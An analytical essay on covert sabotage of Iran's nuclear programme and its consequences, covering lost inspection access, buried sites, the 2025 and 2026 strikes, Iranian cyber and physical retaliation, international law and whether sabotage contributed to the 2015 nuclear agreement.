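In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a workshop in Karaj, near Tehran, that made parts for advanced centrifuges. Iran then removed the International Atomic Energy Agency's four cameras from the site, one of which had been destroyed, and refused for months to let inspectors replace them. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs might have used the cameras to help plan the attack, a claim the agency rejected as absurd.

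Diplomats later said that the workshop was producing parts again by late August, about two months after the attack. The cameras returned only in December, so for roughly four months Iran made centrifuge parts without any outside record of how many. Even a modest number could equip a small secret plant, so the gap in the records may have mattered more than the two months of lost production. Iran soon moved the equipment to Isfahan and then to an underground part of Natanz, where it would be harder for saboteurs to reach.

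Iran reduced monitoring much further in June 2022, when it removed 27 cameras in response to the agency's board criticising it for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Karaj had shown how Iran could use a security argument to keep inspectors out, but Iran did not need an act of sabotage to cut off access again.

### Into the mountain

The site that Salehi announced in 2020 became known as Pickaxe Mountain. It lies 2 km south of the enrichment plants at Natanz. DW reports that inspectors have never been inside, and CSIS writes that Iran has reportedly never answered the IAEA's requests for information about it.

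CSIS tracked what Iran has built outside by combining six years of satellite radar images, which reveal new hard surfaces such as roads and walls, with ordinary satellite photographs. It found heavy construction from 2020 to April 2024, a quieter period until January 2026, and then more activity on the roads than at any earlier time. The first period fits the announcement after the sabotage. The 2026 surge, when Iran paved the roads and strengthened the tunnel entrances with concrete, came after the air strikes of June 2025 and looks much more like a response to them than to the sabotage.

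The site's purpose may also have changed. CSIS thinks it could be the centrifuge assembly hall announced in 2020, a new enrichment plant, or a place for weapons-related work such as turning uranium into metal. An assembly hall would be the least worrying of these, but Iran could later install enrichment cascades in the same tunnels.

Public estimates put the halls at Pickaxe Mountain 80 to 100 metres down. CSIS warns that analysts base such figures on the volume of rock outside the tunnels, which would be the same whether the workers had dug downwards or sideways. The largest American conventional bomb for such targets can reportedly penetrate about 60 metres. The United States got round this limit at Fordow, another deeply buried plant, by dropping 12 of these bombs above a ventilation shaft that carried the blast inside. Iran has presumably reconsidered the ventilation at Pickaxe Mountain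 since then.

Rock offers much less protection against sabotage. The hall that saboteurs wrecked in April 2021 was already underground, and the explosives apparently arrived inside equipment that Iran bought. A mountain has few entrances, which makes it easier to search people and deliveries, but the centrifuges inside still need parts, power and software from outside. Burial may therefore push a determined attacker back towards sabotage, which Iran was first trying to escape.

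The move has been slow and expensive for Iran as well. Iran would presumably have finished the workshop years earlier if it had rebuilt it above ground. Part of the delay from the 2020 explosion may therefore come from the decision to build underground, which would be an unusual case of an adaptation prolonging the setback it was meant to prevent. Iran still benefited in June 2025, when the United States did not attack Pickaxe Mountain and so left it with the one major site it hadn't yet begun to use. FDD (2026), an American think tank that favours pressure on Iran, attributes this to the site being far from ready.

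### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. These open military attacks destroyed far more in 12 days than sabotage had in 20 years.

The main plant at Natanz had about 13,500 centrifuges running when the strikes began. Israel destroyed its electricity supply, and the International Atomic Energy Agency thought the loss of power had probably severely damaged or destroyed all of them. The strikes also destroyed the smaller plant above ground, where Iran had first enriched uranium to 60 per cent, and ruined the facility at Isfahan that turned uranium into the gas used in centrifuges. In November 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that Iran could no longer enrich uranium in any significant quantity or make centrifuges at scale.

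Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to acquire nuclear weapons. But he also warned that a country with enough knowledge can rebuild its capabilities (CNA, *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*).

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The most intense fighting ended in April, but the conflict continued. The agency's report of 13 November 2026 is the latest full account of what happened to the nuclear sites. The Iranian news site Tabnak published a Persian version, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). According to this version, satellite images from March and April showed that the attackers had hit several nuclear sites, and that an attack on 29 March severely damaged the heavy-water plant at Khondab.

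#### The missing uranium

The bombing destroyed centrifuges, but the uranium they had enriched may have survived. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. The 440.9 kg would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

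Much of Iran's highly enriched uranium is probably in tunnels at Isfahan. The agency's report says that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent there, and that satellite images before the second war showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The Indian Express reports that Iran had filled all three entrances with soil by February 2026, which would protect the tunnels against air strikes and make it harder for soldiers to get in. The soil would also slow down anyone in Iran who wanted to remove the uranium.

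The loss of centrifuges lengthens the estimated delay, but uncertainty about where Iran's enriched uranium is could shorten it. If the uranium is buried and Iran has no working cascade, the strikes may have delayed a bomb by years. If Iran moved even a tenth of the uranium to a small hidden plant, it might have material for a weapon within weeks of starting the centrifuges, though it would still have to build the weapon. The strikes killed many of the people who knew how to do that and destroyed their laboratories.

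#### How inspectors lost access

Before June 2025, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day. At the end of that month, the agency withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. Inspectors later returned to some of the undamaged sites, but they lost the rest of their access in stages.

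| Date | Event | Effect on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2025 | Agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections | Procedures for all declared sites, including bombed ones |
| 20 November 2025 | The agency's board demands a full account of the uranium | Iran declares the Cairo agreement void the same day |
| 28 February 2026 | Second war begins | The agency stops its work in Iran again |
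| 9 September 2026 | The board refers Iran to the UN Security Council | No improvement |
| September and October 2026 | Inspectors visit the Bushehr power station | No access anywhere else |

Bombing was the main cause of this collapse. Iran had restricted inspectors many times before, but it had never shut them out of Natanz and Fordow altogether. Diplomatic pressure made matters worse, since Iran ended the Cairo agreement in response to a resolution rather than a new attack. Earlier sabotage contributed less directly, by getting Iran used to treating inspectors as a security risk over the years.

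Iran now says that the threat of attack makes inspection impossible. In a letter of 3 November 2026 it cited the American president's public threats against its nuclear sites, and Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports its position that even discussions on monitoring must wait. The deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has demanded a permanent end to the war first. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at a board meeting on 19 November by accusing Iran of "stonewalling". They argue that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning.

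Iran has an obvious interest in keeping its enemies uncertain about the uranium, and the agency insists that no state may suspend its safeguards obligations. But Iran's security argument has some merit, because an inspector's report on which tunnel holds the uranium would be very useful to anyone planning to bomb it. The Business Times reports that the United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran said could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi answered that the agency would try to protect confidential information.

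### Signs of rebuilding

In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the nuclear facilities damaged in either war, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges within months of Stuxnet, but this time it had restored nothing visible at Natanz or Fordow after 16 months.

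The far greater damage can explain only part of the long gap. Rebuilding a known plant while American and Israeli aircraft can return at will would also waste centrifuges. The gap therefore reflects how long the threat of bombing has lasted as well as how long repairs would take. If the threat ended, Iran might recover faster than its inactivity suggests.

A CNN review of satellite pictures, summarised in the Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*, found repair work at the Parchin military complex and Pickaxe Mountain, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz. Another CNN analysis, from before the second war and mentioned in the Indian Express, showed rebuilt structures at an industrial complex near Isfahan linked to centrifuge production. Iran appears to be giving priority to workshops and tunnels over enrichment halls.

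Iran committed to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme in a memorandum it signed with the United States on 17 June 2026, but CSIS found that construction at Pickaxe Mountain continued at a high rate until the memorandum collapsed in July. This broke the commitment only if digging and concreting count as part of the nuclear programme, which Iran could dispute.

Israeli intelligence reportedly told the United States that Iran had moved centrifuges and parts into the mountain in the autumn of 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this. It saw only construction vehicles and no extra security inside the site, which suggests that the halls weren't yet fit for enrichment, but Iran could still have stored centrifuges there for safekeeping. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*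 describes a second, older tunnel complex nearby, where Iran has also strengthened the entrances. Iran may have moved valuable equipment there instead.

Iran is quickly building a newer site near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain and 62 km from each. Satellite images show the first earthworks in December 2025, tunnelling by April 2026 and the beginnings of an outer fence in November. The fence will enclose about 50 square kilometres. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks the site may be for missiles or other major weapons, although a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026).

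The site's location is weak evidence of a nuclear purpose, since central Iran has many military bases. In *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026), research analyst Sam Lair says that the tunnel entrances resemble those of existing missile bases, but that it is too early to tell what the site is for. Iran began the earthworks six months after the first war, so whatever the tunnels are for, bombing is much more likely than sabotage to have prompted them.

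There is better evidence for a plant at Isfahan, because Iran declared it. Grossi was due to visit this third enrichment site when Israel attacked in June 2025, and no inspector has seen it since. In November 2026 the agency expressed growing concern that it didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The plant may be an empty hall, or it may have been damaged along with the rest of the complex. But a single working cascade there would matter more than all the ruined ones at Natanz, and it would be very hard to detect in satellite images.

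## Retaliation, public anger and precedent

Besides repairing and hiding what foreign states had attacked, Iran itself attacked banks and an oil company abroad from about 2012. Critics of sabotage often count these attacks among the harmful consequences of Stuxnet. They tend to use "backlash" to cover such retaliation, public anger and the precedent sabotage sets for other states. Each of these effects needs its own evidence, because a government can retaliate for an attack its citizens have never heard of, and a state can copy a method without being angry with anyone.

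### The attacks on American banks and Saudi Aramco

The attacks on the banks were crude. The hackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood the banks' websites with traffic. They did this on more than 176 days between late 2011 and mid-2013, according to the US Department of Justice. Fortune (2016) reports that the indictment of seven Iranians listed at least 46 financial institutions and companies. The attacks kept hundreds of thousands of customers from reaching their accounts online, according to Courthouse News. The banks spent tens of millions of dollars responding, or between $400,000 and $2 million each.

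One of the accused also broke into the control system of a dam at Rye, New York, in August and September 2013. The attorney general, Loretta Lynch, said this could have endangered Americans.

The attack on Saudi Aramco, the world's largest oil company, was more destructive. In August 2012 a program called Shamoon erased data on tens of thousands of its computers. The United States has long blamed Iran. Leon Panetta, then the defence secretary, said it was "probably the most destructive attack the private sector has seen to date". The Cato Institute, which regards both campaigns as retaliation for Stuxnet, calls his description hyperbole.

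### How firmly the attacks are tied to Stuxnet

The best evidence of Iran's motive is a secret memo from April 2013, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) prepared for its director, Keith Alexander, before a meeting with his British counterpart. The Intercept (2015) published the memo after Edward Snowden leaked it. International Business Times UK's *Edward Snowden documents* quotes its judgement that the bank attacks were "in retaliation to Western activities" against Iran's nuclear programme. A longer extract in Pacific Sentinel (2015) attributes that judgement to signals intelligence (intercepted communications). The memo is more credible than a public statement because the NSA was briefing its own director and the conclusion was awkward for the United States.

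But "Western activities" covers much more than Stuxnet. Engadget's *NSA leaks suggest Iran learned cyberwarfare from US attacks* (2015) notes that the memo never names the worm. By 2012 Iran could also have been retaliating for the killing of its scientists, or for sanctions that were cutting its banks off from international payments. The sanctions would help explain why it targeted banks.

The order of events doesn't settle the matter. The table draws on the indictment, the memo and a chronology by Anderson and Sadjadpour, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

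| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2010 | VirusBlokAda finds Stuxnet |
| Late 2011 | First attacks on American banks, according to the indictment |
| April 2012 | Two malicious programs, Flame and Wiper, hit Iran's oil industry |
| June 2012 | The New York Times publishes details of Olympic Games |
| August 2012 | Shamoon erases data at Saudi Aramco; the memo dates the start of the bank attacks to this month |
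| September 2012 | Start of Operation Ababil, a series of attacks on American banks |
| Mid-2013 | The bank attacks end |

The three starting dates for the bank attacks are compatible if a few scattered attacks came before the main campaign. Those early attacks can't have been a response to Wiper or the newspaper's revelations, but they could have been Iran's response to Stuxnet, more than a year later.

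The attack on Aramco looks more like a reply to Wiper. According to the memo, as quoted by The Hill, Iran had been "a victim of a similar cyberattack against its own oil industry" that April. Four months later somebody erased the data of an oil company in a country friendly to the United States. If Iran was answering in kind, the damage at Aramco was a consequence of the wider campaign against Iran rather than of nuclear sabotage, because Wiper was aimed at oil and did nothing to delay a bomb. Iran had another fresh grievance that year. According to TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015), its officials had found tools that the United States was preparing to use to spy on or attack Iranian networks.

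Sabotage of the nuclear programme was therefore probably one cause of the bank attacks and a weaker, less direct cause of the attack on Aramco. Nobody knows how much of either would have happened without Stuxnet. The damage was also bearable. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that the cyber competition between the two countries matters less than people think, and the figures for the banks, at least, support this. Aramco suffered more, although nobody has accused Saudi Arabia of helping with Stuxnet.

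### Iranian-linked sabotage in Europe in 2026

European governments have blamed Iran for a much wider range of attacks since the second war began on 28 February 2026. Because these attacks followed the start of open war, they can't be treated as retaliation for covert sabotage alone, and most of them probably shouldn't be treated as retaliation for it at all.

The first attack came about ten days after the American and Israeli strikes started. The Irish Times' *Iran behind 17 low-level ‘hybrid warfare’ attacks in and Europe, analysts say* (2026) describes attacks on Jewish sites in Belgium and the Netherlands and on American banks, followed by arson attacks in Britain. Criminal middlemen had recruited teenagers over Snapchat, some of whom didn't know what they were attacking or for whom. A 17-year-old arrested in Paris over a makeshift bomb outside a Bank of America branch said he had expected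 to be paid €1,000 to €1,400 to frighten somebody's unfaithful girlfriend.

Analysts had no direct proof of Iran's involvement at that stage. They inferred it from the choice of targets, the similar methods and Iran's past use of criminals. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, thinks the group that claimed responsibility for the attacks probably invented incidents in Greece, France and the Netherlands.

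The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, made the fullest count, examining about 80 Iranian operations since October 2023. The National's *Iran sustaining attacks in Europe 'despite arrests'* (2026) reports that the average rose from about one a month before the war to about four a month afterwards. But 24 of these incidents fell in March and April, and the rate then dropped back to the earlier level of one or two a month. The war therefore seems to have added about 20 incidents in its first two months and few since. The share of operations aimed at Jewish communities rose from 21 to 57 per cent, while the share aimed at journalists and dissidents fell from half to 13 per cent.

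Later attacks were fewer but more ambitious. On 27 September police surrounded RAF Fairford, an English air base from which American bombers had attacked Iran, and found petrol in three vans. According to Scripps News' *MI5 chief says Iran is targeting military sites*, Britain's prime minister said Iran's Revolutionary Guards had "almost certainly" directed the plot. Iran denied this and demanded evidence, though it had previously called any base used to attack its territory a legitimate target. The United States withdrew its bombers, so the failed plot may have had more military effect than all the arson.

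Two weeks later, on the night of 11 October, hackers took over the refrigeration controls at about 700 French supermarkets, butchers and food factories and turned up the temperature. Tons of food spoiled and at least 15 fires broke out. One supermarket owner put the national cost at tens of millions of euros (The Straits Times, *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*). The French cyber agency said the hackers also attacked several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects" (MTPR, *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks*, 2026).

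On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of the Revolutionary Guards, citing the computers the hackers had used, similarities to the unit's earlier intrusions, and traces of Farsi. The Farsi is weak evidence because anyone could have planted it. The similarities are stronger evidence, though outsiders can't check them. Iran rejected the accusations as "baseless", according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). Infobae's *La Unión Europea prepara nuevas sanciones contra Irán por los ciberataques* (2026) reports that nobody has officially attributed a second wave on 2 November, when shops in seven other countries found their freezers set to 50 °C.

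The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Fridges to fighter bases* links the new targets to the war. Iran may be trying to deter further strikes, or to punish governments that let American aircraft use their bases. It used to avoid European military bases and infrastructure for fear of harsh retaliation, but that fear is presumably weaker once a country is already being bombed.

Even the attacks before the war are poor evidence that Iran was retaliating for sabotage. Tahir (2025), in *Iranian threat to UK ramps up with 20 plots uncovered last year*, reports that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had tracked more than 20 potentially lethal Iran-backed plots in 12 months. It had previously counted the same number over the period from January 2022 to October 2024. The head of MI5 said the plots were meant to silence Iran's opponents abroad, which Iran had been trying to do for decades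 before anyone sabotaged its centrifuges.

### Public anger in Iran

To measure a public backlash, pollsters would have to ask Iranians the same question about the nuclear programme shortly before and after an attack. No one seems to have published such polls for any of the sabotage. A rise in support over several years wouldn't be enough to show a backlash, since sanctions, elections or negotiations could have caused it. People also may not give pollsters honest answers about a policy their government treats as a matter of loyalty.

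Some operations can't have angered the public at the time because they were hidden. In 2009, for example, the public didn't know that Stuxnet was breaking centrifuges. Public anger is therefore mainly a risk with killings and explosions, or with hidden operations that somebody later exposes.

The Iranian government's public actions are better documented, but they are weak evidence of what ordinary people thought. By February 2012, a month after Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan's death, the authorities were building something like a cult around the murdered scientists. They probably did so partly out of real grief and partly to encourage other engineers to stay in dangerous jobs. Announcements of arrests are even harder to interpret, because the authorities decide whom to call a foreign agent and may make arrests out of fear or to look competent after failing to prevent an attack.

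There is some evidence that sabotage and other pressure hardened Iran's leadership. Trita Parsi, who has interviewed Iranian officials at length, says that Iran deliberately expanded its programme to show that coercion wouldn't work without concessions. The Cato Institute uses this as an argument against further covert action. But the officials had good reason to tell Parsi that pressure had failed, and he was describing a response to Western pressure in general. The December 2020 law is similarly hard to attribute to Mohsen Fakhrizadeh's killing alone.

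Anger in a third country can restrain a sabotage campaign more than anger in the target country. In the 1960s, the West German reaction did more to restrain Israel's campaign against the engineers in Egypt than Egyptian anger did.

### What experiments suggest about demands for retaliation

Polling is lacking, but researchers can use survey experiments to compare how people react to different attacks. Vićić and colleagues summarise several from a group that includes Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Daphna Canetti. In one from 2023, even seemingly inconsequential cyberattacks caused psychological distress. In another, from 2022, the effect on support for retaliation depended on how lethal the attack was. Gross, Canetti and Dana Vashdi had earlier found effects on attitudes to security, civil liberties and military retaliation.

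The finding about lethality fits the events of 2012, when the attacks on the banks and Aramco killed nobody and Americans didn't demand a war over them. The finding also suggests that killing scientists is more likely than breaking centrifuges to make a public want revenge. But reactions in an experiment may fade quickly, and a person who favours retaliation in a questionnaire doesn't have to live with the consequences. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on Iranians, whose reactions matter most here.

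Maher argues that people in the attacking country may see the target's retaliation as unprovoked aggression, because they don't know what their own government has done. They may then press their leaders to hit back harder, which could lead to a conflict that neither government wanted. An openly announced attack carries less of this risk because people know why the other side is angry.

The United States in 2013 partly fit his description, but the escalation he feared didn't follow. The NSA's director had been told that the bank attacks were retaliation, but the public could read this only when the memo leaked in February 2015. The Obama administration waited until March 2016 to charge seven people, whom it was unlikely to catch while they stayed in Iran. However, newspapers had described Olympic Games in June 2012, so Americans already knew something about the operation. A fairer test would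 need an operation that stayed secret and a reprisal that killed people, and this record contains no such case.

### Copied code and copied ideas

An attacker who uses a malicious program also risks giving the target a copy of it. The target can take the program apart, repair the weakness it exploited and reuse parts of the code. By one estimate that the Cato Institute cites, Stuxnet infected more than 100,000 computers around the world, so many people besides the Iranians could study it.

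Stuxnet's most distinctive code was of little use to anyone else, because it was written for the pipes, valves and motors of one plant. The parts that broke into Windows were easier to reuse, but only until users patched Windows. The ideas behind an attack stay useful for longer. The NSA memo raised the concern that Iran was learning from attacks against it, and cited the attack on Aramco as the example. The program used against Aramco was probably modelled on Wiper, which had been used against Iran, because both destroyed data. We Need More Science's *NSA Acknowledges What We All Feared* (2015) reports a belief that Wiper also inspired the attacks that erased data at South Korean banks and broadcasters in March 2013 and later at Sony Pictures. The United States blames both on North Korea. If that is right, a method first used against Iran spread to a state that was not involved in the original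 conflict.

It is difficult to prove that one attack inspired another, however, and nobody needed Wiper to get the idea of erasing a disk. The same doubt applies to the attack on French refrigerators, which took over industrial controllers, as Stuxnet did. Stuxnet took years to prepare, but experts told Reuters that the refrigerator attack looked easy, and the manufacturer said that several units were obsolete or running outdated software. Iran could have carried it out without learning anything from Stuxnet's code. At most, Stuxnet may have helped persuade governments that such equipment was worth attacking.

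### The law of peacetime sabotage

No treaty defines sabotage. Ken Watkin, formerly the Canadian forces' most senior lawyer, writes in Articles of War's *Intelligence Wars* (2026) that it is "not prohibited by international law". He is writing about armed conflict, where saboteurs are bound by the same rules on targets and treachery as other fighters. Members of armed forces can't be prosecuted for lawful sabotage in a war, but an agent who plants a bomb in a warehouse in peacetime is an ordinary criminal under local law.

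The main rules for the state that sent the agent are in the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Neither article mentions sabotage, so each operation has to be judged on whether it counts as force and whether it is grave enough to count as an armed attack.

The Tallinn Manual, a study by international lawyers that doesn't bind any state, applies these rules to cyber operations. It counts a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. By that test, breaking a thousand centrifuges with code is much like breaking them with explosives, and the manual's experts treated Stuxnet as a use of force. They disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack, which would have given Iran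 a right to reply with force. No court has ruled on Stuxnet.

Among the other methods in this record, a bomb inside a centrifuge base is clearly a use of force. False drawings and falsified calculations probably aren't, because they destroy nothing, but they may still violate the target's sovereignty or the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. Lawyers disagree about how broadly those rules apply.

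The attacker's best legal defence is that it was protecting itself from a future nuclear attack. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but it is hard to argue that this covers a programme years away from a bomb. Iran had defied the UN Security Council's demands to stop enriching uranium, but this does not help the attacker's case much. A state may respond to another's unlawful act with measures that would normally be unlawful, but not with force.

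A state that has sabotaged another country's programme is in a weaker position to object when others commit sabotage. When the United States charged the Iranian hackers, Lynch declared that "we will not allow any individual, group, or nation to sabotage American financial institutions". Iran could answer that the United States had sabotaged its enrichment plant first. The United States could reasonably reply that banks and supermarkets aren't suspected weapons programmes. But it would then be arguing about which targets are acceptable, and could no longer make the simpler claim that states shouldn't sabotage each other in peacetime.

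So far this inconsistency seems to have done little harm among allies. Fourteen countries jointly condemned Iran's plots in 2025, and the European Union was preparing new sanctions in November 2026. It may have done more harm among governments that already distrusted the United States, but decisions that depended on it are hard to find.

### Does secrecy prevent escalation?

Defenders of covert action reply that secrecy reduces the danger of retaliation. Austin Carson, a political scientist, makes this argument most fully in *Secret Wars* (2018). Governments often hide their part in a conflict to keep it limited, and a rival who finds out often helps to keep the secret. Soviet pilots fought American aircraft in the Korean War, for example, and American leaders who knew about it said nothing in public. A leader can let an attack pass while it remains deniable, because ignoring it makes him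 look weak only once it is common knowledge.

The early cases fit this fairly well. France refused to accuse anyone of the bombing at La Seyne-sur-Mer. After Stuxnet was exposed, Ahmadinejad played down the damage, and there was no known reprisal for more than a year. Iran then hid its own role in the bank attacks, and the United States did not bring public charges until nearly three years after they ended. By then the two countries had concluded a nuclear agreement, which might have been harder to reach amid public accusations. But Iran may instead have lacked the skill to respond sooner, and American prosecutors may have needed the time.

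Secrecy worked less well once Israel's role was an open secret. By 2021 Iran was blaming Israel within hours of an explosion, and Israeli officials were hinting that their country was responsible. Iran didn't go to war, but it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. A deniable attack may have helped both governments avoid bombing each other that year while making the nuclear problem worse.

Secrecy also did not prevent eventual open war between Israel and Iran. This is only a partial objection to Carson, because Israel abandoned secrecy in June 2025 without being forced to by Iranian retaliation for sabotage. Deniability makes it easier for the target to hold back, but it does not restrain an attacker who decides that sabotage isn't enough.

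Iran's opponents faced the same choice after the attacks of 2026. The Pentagon hasn't said whether hackers caused the refrigerator failures that spoiled food at American military shops over the summer, though officials privately suspect Iran. France and Britain have accused Iran openly. The European Council on Foreign Relations wants European governments to do so jointly. It thinks Iran's refusal to claim the attacks suggests that Iran hasn't decided how far to go, and that publicity might strengthen those in Tehran who oppose them. Carson's argument implies that this is risky, because voters who are told who was responsible may expect their government to respond. The Council suggests that Europeans could use that risk by privately warning Iran that more attacks may turn their publics in favour of the war.

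## What the gained time was used for

The case for sabotaging Iran's nuclear programme depended on what other policies could achieve during the delay. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist quoted in the Maclean's article *War by any other name*, described the strategy as slowing the programme through covert action while tightening sanctions until Iran agreed to negotiate. He saw no better alternative, because Iran might get a nuclear weapon even if it was bombed.

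Supporters of sabotage say it made a settlement more attractive to Iran and kept Israel from bombing while the sanctions took effect. But the delay may have let Iran's opponents put off a compromise they would eventually have to accept.

### What brought Iran to the 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It promised to remove two thirds of its centrifuges, enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, send nearly all its enriched uranium abroad, redesign a reactor that could have made plutonium, and accept much closer inspection. In return the other governments lifted their nuclear sanctions.

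| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2006 | The six powers hint that Iran could eventually keep some enrichment |
| December 2006 | First UN sanctions |
| Late 2009 to early 2010 | Unusual numbers of centrifuges break at Natanz |
| June 2010 | Much heavier UN sanctions; VirusBlokAda finds Stuxnet |
| Late 2011 to early 2012 | Israel's debate about bombing Iran reaches its peak |
| 2012 | The European Union bans Iranian oil and cuts Iran's banks off from the main international payments network |
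| Summer 2012 | Secret American–Iranian talks begin in Oman |
| June 2013 | Iranians elect Hassan Rouhani president |
| August 2013 | The United States offers to consider very limited enrichment |
| November 2013 | Interim agreement |
| July 2015 | Final agreement |

The Oman meetings began a year before Rouhani's election, so his election can't have started the talks. It did speed them up, since he had campaigned partly on getting sanctions lifted. The American offer on enrichment came later still. It may have been necessary for a deal, but the six powers had suggested a similar idea in 2006 without success. Richard Nephew, an American sanctions official, later said Iran had long assumed it would keep an enrichment programme.

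Stuxnet also fits the dates poorly, because it did most of its known damage more than two years before the talks in Oman. In 2009, the year the unusual breakages began, President Ahmadinejad was interested in a proposal to exchange much of Iran's low-enriched uranium for reactor fuel, but he rejected it under pressure from domestic critics who called him weak. If the breakages had shaken the leadership's confidence, the effect was too small to outweigh that criticism.

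Sanctions fit much better. The Lowy Institute reports that Iran exported 2.5 million barrels of crude oil a day in 2011. Exports had roughly halved by 2013, and inflation reached 40 per cent. The institute says talks replaced the threat of war because of "essentially sanctions, but also sabotage".

But sanctions weren't enough by themselves. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran's oil exports fell even further, to below half a million barrels a day in 2020. Iran responded by expanding its programme, probably because it no longer believed concessions would bring relief. Before 2015 the Obama administration had worked hard to make the promise of relief credible. It separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and terrorism, and negotiated a law that made it difficult for Congress to block a deal.

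In the Belfer Center analysis, Sanger argues that if economic pressure alone could work, North Korea would have given up its nuclear programme two decades earlier. That is a fair argument against giving sanctions all the credit, but it doesn't show that sabotage was the deciding factor. Iran faced both severe sanctions and repeated sabotage in 2020 and 2021, and no agreement followed.

Rovner and colleagues think sabotage played a smaller part. They distinguish between sabotage that enables another policy, by creating the conditions for it, and sabotage that enhances the policy, by adding to its effect. They attribute the 2015 agreement to sanctions and diplomatic incentives, and think sabotage helped at best by making Iran's leaders fear that any attempt to cheat would fail.

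Spying may have helped the talks with Iran more than sabotage did. American negotiators chose not to demand a full confession of Iran's past weapons work, because such a demand could have wrecked the talks. A White House official later said that they already knew enough, and might have pressed harder if their intelligence had been worse. Sabotage depends on the same kind of access to a programme's secrets, but a government can have that access without carrying out sabotage.

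Sabotage could also make the talks harder. According to Derasat's *Unstated Factor in Iran Talks*, Iran tried to buy a special aluminium but received a substitute. The Iranians discovered the switch before installing the aluminium tubes, and then said they were racing to develop a much faster centrifuge. That centrifuge became a major sticking point in the negotiations. Iran would probably have wanted a better centrifuge anyway, but the attempted sabotage gave it a good excuse to develop one.

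#### Delay, leverage and compulsion

The results for 2006 to 2015 are modest by the tests Maher later proposed. Sabotage delayed Iran's enrichment by some months and may well have added to American leverage. The evidence that it compelled Iran to accept limits is weakest, because the timing suggests that Iran did so in response to sanctions combined with a believable offer to lift them.

Maher wrote in 2012 that diplomatic pressure, sanctions and veiled threats had all had "little or no success". This was a reasonable judgement at the time, but the heaviest sanctions were only just taking effect. His worry that covert action would make compromise harder also looks overstated, since Iran did compromise three years later. Ratner, a former State Department appointee, was more cautious in *The U.S.-Iran Covert War*. He thought covert action was unlikely to force Iran to meet its nuclear obligations,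 a prediction that has held up better.

The Diplomat's *The Trick to Sabotaging Iran* (2011) was more hopeful that cumulative pressure would weaken Iran's determination. It cited an alleged plot to kill the Saudi ambassador in Washington and the storming of the British embassy in Tehran as possible signs that Iran was already reacting. If these were responses to covert action, they look more like anger than weakening resolve.

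### Sabotage as a substitute for air strikes

Some good contemporary evidence supports the claim that sabotage kept Israel from bombing Iran. A commentary in The Washington Post (January 2011) reported that American officials saw "a little bit of space" before any military showdown, because sanctions, sabotage and Iran's own technical problems had slowed the programme. Moshe Yaalon, Israel's deputy prime minister, said the West had up to three years to stop Iran from making a bomb. Meir Dagan, the departing head of Mossad, said Iran couldn't build one before 2015, partly because of unspecified "measures". The commentary concluded that the "war fever" of the previous summer had broken.

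In Israel's debate over an air strike, leaders' beliefs about the delay mattered more than its true length. Even if Stuxnet delayed Iran by only a few months, an estimate of several years could help opponents of a strike win the argument. Dagan opposed a strike and had run much of the covert campaign, so he had two reasons to give a long estimate.

But Israel soon began debating a strike again. The debate peaked in late 2011 and early 2012, and in February 2012 Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, thought an attack that spring was likely. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, later said that before the talks the two countries were "closer to war" than at any time since 1979. If sabotage had calmed Israel, the effect lasted about a year.

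One reason is that the strongest supporters of a strike were worried about a different deadline. Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, feared that Iran would soon reach a "zone of immunity", in which an Israeli attack would do too little damage to be worth the risks. Iran was approaching that point by moving enrichment into the mountain at Fordow, and breaking centrifuges at Natanz did nothing to stop that move.

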